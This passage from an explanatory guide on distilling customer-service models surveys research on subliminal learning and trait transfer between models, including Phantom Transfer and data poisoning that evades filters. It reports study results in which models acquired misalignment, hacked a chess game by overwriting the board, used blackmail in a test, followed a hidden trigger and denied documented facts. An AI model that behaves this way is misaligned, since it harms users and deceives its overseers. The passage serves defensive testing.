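It can be read as the effective number of different texts. A hundred identical replies score 1, a hundred with nothing in common score 100, and two groups of 50 identical replies score 2 if the groups have nothing in common.

Random nonsense would score well on nearly all of these checks, so the company also has to measure whether the replies are correct. If they are correct but too similar, the company can start from a wider range of real customer questions, use several differently worded prompts or have a second model write some of the replies. Raising the temperature also increases variety but can introduce mistakes. The most direct test is to train one small student model on the original set and another on the more varied one, then have people compare their answers to new questions.

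## Traits passed on through data that looks harmless

Anyone who reads enough of the replies will notice repeated openings and too many bullet points, but a student model can also acquire a trait of its annotator from data that has no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described this effect, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026. The effect poses little risk to the hazard classifier, which can only answer yes or no, but it could affect the student that writes router replies.

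### Numbers from a model told to love owls

The experiment used two copies of the same model. The researchers gave one copy, the annotator, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on those lists without the owl instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

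The student model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Code and worked mathematics solutions could also carry a preference.

In a more worrying version, the researchers used an annotator they had fine-tuned to be broadly *misaligned*, meaning harmful or hostile on many subjects. Its students became misaligned too, even though the filter also removed numbers with negative associations. One violent answer became the headline of a Live Science report by Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

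The effect usually didn't appear when the two models had different origins. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a Qwen student didn't come to prefer owls after training on GPT-4.1's numbers. Shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroyed the signal, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes as a sign that the data carries no meaning in the ordinary sense. The lists therefore don't seem to contain a coded message about owls that any model could learn.

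### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the base model matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, θ₀. A small training step changes the annotator's parameters by Δ_A. The student then takes one small step to make its outputs more like the annotator's, on any inputs at all, and this changes its parameters by Δ_S. The theorem says that

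Δ_S · Δ_A ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A negative total would mean that the student had moved away from the annotator, and the theorem rules this out.

The proof is short if the student's penalty is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. For small changes, the annotator's outputs shift by JΔ_A, where J is a table showing how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student's step is then

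Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_A,

where η is the step size, a positive number. Multiplying by Δ_A gives η‖JΔ_A‖², which is a positive number times a sum of squares and so can't be negative. The same J appears twice because the models start from the same parameters. With different starting points there would be two different tables, and the total could be negative.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, *a* and *b*, and training the annotator raised *a* by 3 and lowered *b* by 1. Their sum, *a* + *b*, rose by 2. Training the student to match only this sum raises both of its parameters by 1. The change in *b* is in the wrong direction, but the dot product of the two models' changes is positive, 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2, and the student is closer to the annotator overall. Training on one output has therefore changed both parameters and anything else that depends on them. In the same way, training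 on numbers could change a model's answers about animals.

The theorem allows the total to be zero, in which case nothing transfers. It also covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned once the annotator has moved far from the starting point. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change the annotator's parameters. It fits the misaligned annotators better, because the researchers had fine-tuned them.

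Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small handwritten-digit recognition network with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls "ghost outputs". The annotator learned to recognise digits in the usual way. The student started from the same initial parameters as the annotator and learned only to imitate the annotator's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

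The student never saw a digit in training but recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At a typical step, the direction that improved imitation was almost unrelated to the direction that improved digit recognition (the average cosine similarity was 0.008, where 1 means identical directions). But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. Removing the part of each step that helped with digits reduced accuracy to 10%, while the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that these small effects caused the digit recognition in a small image network, though language models may work differently.

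### Transmission through paraphrases

Few projects train on lists of numbers, so in March 2026 Gisler and colleagues tested whether traits also pass through ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Software removed any mention of the animal, and a judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

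This student named dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls wasn't statistically significant.

Using sentences that were unflattering to the animal made little difference. When the annotator told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences calling them vicious bullies, its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often. A second judge model rechecked the paraphrases and rejected only 1–2% of those the first had accepted. However, no person systematically checked the meaning of the paraphrases, so slight differences in wording might explain part of the effect.

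### Whether the effect is an accident of the training settings

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), argued that the effect is fragile. *LoRA* is a cheap fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W₀, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin tables, the *rank* r is their width, and α controls the size of the correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536 trainable numbers.

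In experiments on a Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects faded at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. At the best rank, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same prompt. When the test used no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

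*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned part of this in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank, and it was too small for the lowest ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists from an annotator told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

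Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when there were 500,000 different lists. High-rank students trained 40 times on 10,000 lists acquired less of the preference than those trained twice on 25,800 lists, so repeating a small set didn't make up for having fewer different lists.

Feng and colleagues suggest that anything that keeps a student close to its starting point favours simple changes, such as a liking for cats. Penalties on large parameter changes had the same effect as a low rank. This is unwelcome because a developer might add such penalties to prevent side effects. But the researchers reported each student's results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary project would get.

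Their correction doesn't affect the finding about system prompts, because they tested students with the same default prompt as in training. That finding isn't very reassuring for companies, though, since most deploy a student with the prompt they trained it on. The effect is sensitive to settings, but some of the settings that favour it are ordinary, including LoRA, which is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

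### Steering vectors and random numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered an explanation that does cover system prompts. They computed a steering vector, a set of values that can be added to a model's internal calculations. To get it, they averaged the changes that an instruction such as "You love cats" made to those calculations. When they removed the vector's component from the annotator's calculations as it wrote its numbers, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared. When they added the vector without giving the instruction, the preference still transferred.

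Training also shifted the student's internal calculations in nearly the same direction. If the explanation is right, a trait won't transfer when its vector can't steer the model, and this held for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. The explanation also accounts for most failures to transfer traits between base models, because different models represent "cat" in different directions.

The explanation is probably incomplete. Undoing the shift in the student removed only a little over half of the acquired behaviour. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect needs LoRA and an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size separately, but Feng and colleagues produced the effect without either by using more data.

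Dubiński and colleagues found that a single steering vector can't fully explain how some abilities transfer. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the best steering vector they could find reached 48.8%.

They also tested whether a tendency to cheat could transfer. In a chess game that the model could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board, students trained on numbers from a cheating annotator tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, an annotator answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the name was a man's.

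In the chess and French experiments, the students learned from the annotator's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain more information than the text. Many hosted models return only text, so a project that uses them is less exposed to this kind of transfer.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no annotator. They generated lists of random numbers with ordinary software and estimated how training on each number would affect a small Llama model's chance of naming elephants. They then trained fresh copies of the model on the lists, ignoring the 27% of numbers estimated to lower that chance the most. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Ignoring a random 27% of the numbers barely changed the share.

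The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Long and Paulo call the result preliminary and don't know what causes it. The result suggests that each model has accidental links between numbers and animals, and that choosing which data to keep can be enough to change a student's behaviour.

A judge model could therefore, in principle, pass on a trait by selecting data, even if people wrote all of it. Feng and colleagues describe a related method that picks preference pairs from existing collections based on how an instruction about owls changes a model's ratings of the answers. Both methods choose examples specifically to produce the trait, so they don't show that an ordinary quality score would have a similar effect.

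### Phantom Transfer

Preferences can also pass to a student with a different base model, although the findings above suggest that such a student should be fairly safe. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1 write short answers to ordinary requests while instructed to favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They then removed answers with detectable references to the target. Students from several other model families still acquired the preference.

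None of the 11 tested defences applied to the data consistently stopped the transfer. Without an effective defence, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50% of its answers about favourites after training on Gemma's data. The figure was 56% after a judge model that knew exactly how the attack worked had filtered the data, and still 44% after another model had paraphrased every answer.

This is probably not the same phenomenon as in the number experiments. Feng and colleagues cite two investigations that trace Phantom Transfer to very faint clues in the meaning of the text, and report that people and models can often identify the preference by reading the data. One of the answers the filter caught listed "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. Many answers could contain similar clues that are too faint to be caught by a filter that judges each answer on its own.

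This explanation fits the evidence well. Models from different families learn similar associations from human text, so such clues could work across families even though accidental links between numbers and animals don't. Open-ended prompts, which give the annotator more choice of words, also transferred the preference much better than narrower prompts. If the explanation is right, Phantom Transfer is less mysterious than subliminal learning but a bigger practical problem, because choosing a different base model doesn't prevent it.

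Two other studies show the limits of screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that deliberately harmful training data can pass safety checks. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective.

### Quirks that survived filtering

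Unwanted traits can also spread when nobody has planted them. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three quirks of Gemini models. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and used blackmail in a contrived test.

The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the Olmo project. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the student model doubted the date and engaged in blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when the student was trained on the project's original answers to the same prompts instead. The student's distress depended more on the prompts than on which model had answered them.

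Removing the relevant examples hardly helped. Doubts about the date persisted after the researchers dropped all 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail persisted after they dropped the 540 that involved role-play. But replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the Olmo project's removed the behaviour. This is likely because a student trained without those examples infers what to do from Gemini's remaining answers, while the replacements show it a different way to behave.

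Both models in this experiment were from the Gemini family. However, they had different starting parameters, and the traits didn't pass to the student in simple proportion to their strength in the annotator. Google DeepMind counts both facts as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, tested the same idea with open-weight models from different families. Qwen3.5 often denies documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors. After training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, a small Llama model denied about 35% of such facts, up from about 1%. A filter had removed every answer it flagged as sensitive, only four of the 20,000. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the denials to about 5%.

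The table compares results from both studies in which the annotator and student came from different developers.

| Study | Annotator | Student | Trait | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite | 74%, compared with 0% for a control |
| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Naming Catholicism as a favourite | 12%, compared with 0% for a control |
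| Conmy | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | Blackmail in a test | Rose from 5% to 26% |
| Conmy | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B | Blackmail in a test | 0–1% |
| Conmy | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Denying documented facts | Rose from 1% to 35% |

Traits therefore transfer between model families, but unevenly. Deleting role-play prompts again did not change the Nemotron student's blackmail rate. Replacing the answers to those prompts lowered it to 8.7%, still above the 2% rate of the model that supplied the replacements.

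### Choosing an annotator with a different base

A company can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by choosing an annotator whose base model differs from the student's. The theorem, the failed transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen and the steering-vector experiments all support this advice for signals that carry no meaning, but it isn't a guarantee. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for trees and colours passed between various small models when students trained on the annotator's full probabilities. Using a different base model also doesn't reliably stop the student from picking up traits through clues in the meaning of the text.

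The company may not be able to tell whether two hosted models share a base, because providers often don't disclose this information. Fine-tuning an OpenAI model on another OpenAI model's answers avoids the contractual question of whether the router student competes with OpenAI, but the two models may then share a base. Gisler and colleagues did this when they trained GPT-4.1 nano on its own paraphrases through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

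Sharing a base model matters most if the annotator has a trait that the student's original model lacks. An instruction such as "You are a passionate fan of our brand" could give the annotator such a trait, so the company should leave instructions like this out of its prompts unless it wants the student to behave that way. None of these experiments tested an everyday instruction like this, so the evidence supports this precaution only indirectly.

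### Testing the student's behaviour

The evidence favours testing the finished student model over filtering its training data, because filters failed in multiple studies. When Draganov and colleagues asked students with a planted preference direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge model flagged something odd in 100% of the evaluations. It also flagged something odd in 30% of the evaluations of a clean student, so a company needs a clean model for comparison. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

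The questions should cover more than the trait the company suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences related to the annotator's often rose more than the annotator's own. Questions that ask for one-word answers can also miss a trait. Many of the students Feng and colleagues trained named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned the annotator's animal in everyday answers. The company should therefore ask for longer replies too, with both the system prompt from training and the one customers' conversations will have.

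A trait that appears in 2% of replies has about a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 150 replies. Measuring whether it has become more common takes many more replies, especially if the original model already shows it. GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, named dolphins 31.8% of the time before any training.

### Comparing students of different annotators

The company could also have two annotators from different families answer the same router questions, train a student on each set of answers with identical settings, and ask both students the same test questions. If only one student promises refunds that the company doesn't offer, its annotator's answers are the likely cause. Training each student more than once is best, because chance also affects the result. In Conmy's experiment, three runs with the same data gave blackmail rates between 21% and 31%.

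Google DeepMind traced the date and blackmail quirks in much this way, and Conmy's results are consistent with theirs, so the method has moderately good support. Its main weakness is that it can't reveal a trait both annotators share, such as one each acquired by training on a third model's answers. It also doubles the cost of writing the answers and training the student, but for a small student that may be only a few dollars.

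Once the company has found an unwanted trait, it should try replacing the answers that seem to cause it, since deleting them worked poorly in both studies. Finding those answers takes some guesswork. For example, it was far from obvious that role-play prompts would affect blackmail. The company should therefore retrain the student model after each replacement and check whether the trait is gone.
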